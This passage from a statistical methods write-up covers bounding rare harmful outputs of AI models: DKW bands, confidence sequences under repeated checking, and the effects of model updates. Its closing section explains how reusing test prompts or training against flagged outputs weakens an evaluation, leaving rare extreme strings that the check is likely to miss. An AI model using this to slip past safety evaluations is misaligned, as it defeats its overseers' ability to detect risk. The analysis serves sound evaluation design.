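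If the developer can rank candidates in advance from safest to riskiest, as with Dong and Ganesh's ordered list, α does not need to be divided among them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general rule of testing candidates in that order, each at the full α, and stopping at the first failure.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

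An exceedance limit also requires choosing a threshold c. The evaluator can keep some freedom in that choice by fixing a grid of thresholds in advance or by using a separate batch of samples to choose c, as described earlier.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every threshold at once. In the one-sided form that Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves for all failure probabilities, it states that with probability at least 1 − α, for every c,

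P(L > c) ≤ (share of samples above c) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The margin is the same at every threshold, so it is wider than necessary in the tail, where the observed share varies much less than near the median. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that the margin can instead scale with the standard deviation at each threshold, but with a factor involving ln ln n that no method can avoid. They don't specify their constants, but Reeve gives a version with explicit constants.

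The last option sets c to the sample value at a rank chosen in advance, such as the largest. With the largest value, P(L > c) can exceed p only if all n samples fall below the point that L exceeds with probability p. This happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as for a fixed threshold. The table compares all the options at n = 100,000 and 99% confidence.

| How the evaluator chooses c | Limit with no sample above c | Limit with 1% of samples above c |
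|---|---|---|
| Fixed before sampling | 0.0046% | 1.08% |
| At a rank fixed in advance | 0.0046% | 1.08% |
| From a fixed grid of 20 | 0.0076% | 1.11% |
| On one half, tested on the other | 0.0092% | 1.11% |
| Freely, with Reeve's adaptive band | 0.016% | 1.16% |
| Freely, with the uniform margin | 0.48% | 1.48% |

A drawback of the split is that the second half has a 50% chance of containing a value larger than the maximum of the first half, so the evaluator has to set c somewhat above that maximum.

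The uniform margin is loose for rare exceedances but very good for clipped means. With low values raised to −10, the average of min(L, c) is −10 plus the area under P(L > t) from −10 to c. Adding √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the observed share of samples above each t therefore adds (c + 10)·√(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the mean, which is Hoeffding's margin for a fixed c. An evaluator using Hoeffding's inequality can choose the clipping point after seeing the data without widening the margin. The empirical Bernstein margin does need a correction for that choice.

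### Checking repeatedly

Evaluators often look at results as they arrive and stop when the bound is good enough, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) includes a simulation in which the chance that such an interval had missed the mean at least once kept growing over 100,000 draws. Wang and Ramdas note that intervals from Chebyshev's inequality are certain to miss the mean eventually.

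A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that satisfies

Pr[the interval contains the true value at every n] ≥ 1 − α.

Howard and colleagues show that an interval is valid at all sample sizes simultaneously exactly when it is valid at every stopping time, so the evaluator may stop for any reason, including that the result looks good.

The betting method for bounded variables already gives a bound that stays valid under repeated checks. Suppose the true mean is m and the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. Stopping cannot raise the expected capital above 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

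To test whether P(L > c) could be p, the gambler's best bet is to stake everything on each sample falling below c. Each such sample multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − p). As long as no exceedance has appeared, the limit ln(1/α)/n is valid whenever the evaluator stops, with no widening. The first exceedance wipes out the capital, and this gambler can certify nothing afterward. Putting half the money on a more cautious bet avoids bankruptcy, and with no exceedances in 100,000 samples it raises the limit only from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.

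For averages, the intervals do widen. Howard and colleagues give a closed formula which, for a quantity with range R, has the margin

(R/2) · 1.7·√((ln ln(2n) + 0.72·ln(10.4/α))/n).

In the earlier clipped example, with R = 30, n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, this margin is 0.22 nats, against 0.154 for a fixed sample size. Howard and colleagues report that a better version of their method stays within a factor of two of the usual large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in n. Extending the guarantee to every threshold as well as every sample size widens the margin by a similar factor. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) gives a band with a margin of 0.88% at 95% confidence and n = 100,000, compared with 0.43% for the fixed-sample band.

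An evaluator who needs only a few looks can divide α among them. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that updating the interval only when the sample has doubled gives the best possible rate, because earlier intervals remain valid. With eight looks, at 1,000 samples and each doubling up to 128,000, the exceedance limit at the last look is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single look at 128,000.

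Confidence sequences are still possible under heavy tails if the evaluator knows an upper bound on a moment. Wang and Ramdas adapt Catoni's estimator to a known variance bound, and the width shrinks as √(ln ln n/n). Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance*, extend the method to moments of order r between 1 and 2, where the width shrinks as ln n/n^((r−1)/r). For r = 1.5, this is the slow n^(−1/3) rate again, multiplied by ln n.

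A confidence sequence remains valid whenever sampling stops, but its bound may not apply after the system changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons to expect change after release, such as users who adapt to earlier answers, new retrieval sources and model updates. Howard and colleagues' sequences remain valid when the mean drifts, but they then bound the average over past samples. After a million runs with no exceedances, the upper limit on the exceedance rate is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. If an update then raises the true rate to one in 1,000, that limit is still correct for the old system but too low for the new one.

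### Training against the check

Fresh samples from the finished system restore the statistical guarantee however the developer trained the system, because training cannot depend on samples that have not been drawn yet. Reusing test material breaks this independence. Suppose the evaluator keeps the same 100,000 prompts and random seeds and tells the developer only whether each new model passes. After b answers, the developer could have any of 2ᵇ different models, so the evaluator has to divide α by 2ᵇ. Each answer therefore adds (ln 2)/n to the exceedance limit, and 20 answers raise it from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

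Training directly on the test samples is far worse. A small add-on with one million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Dividing α by that number gives an upper limit of 111 on a probability, which guarantees nothing.

Even with fresh samples, training leaves behind the unlikely outputs with extreme ratios, which the check is least able to detect. Suppose a model emits a string with L = 10,000 in 1% of runs, and the developer trains against every flagged output, drawing 100,000 samples per round. Each round makes the string rarer. Once its probability is near one in 100,000, a typical round contains it once or not at all, leaving little to train on. The string still adds 0.1 nats to the KL, and the next check has a 37% chance of missing it. Training also improves the sample variance and the fitted tail index by removing the part of the tail that they measure, which makes them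 worse evidence for a moment limit than they were before training. The exceedance limit from fresh samples remains valid.
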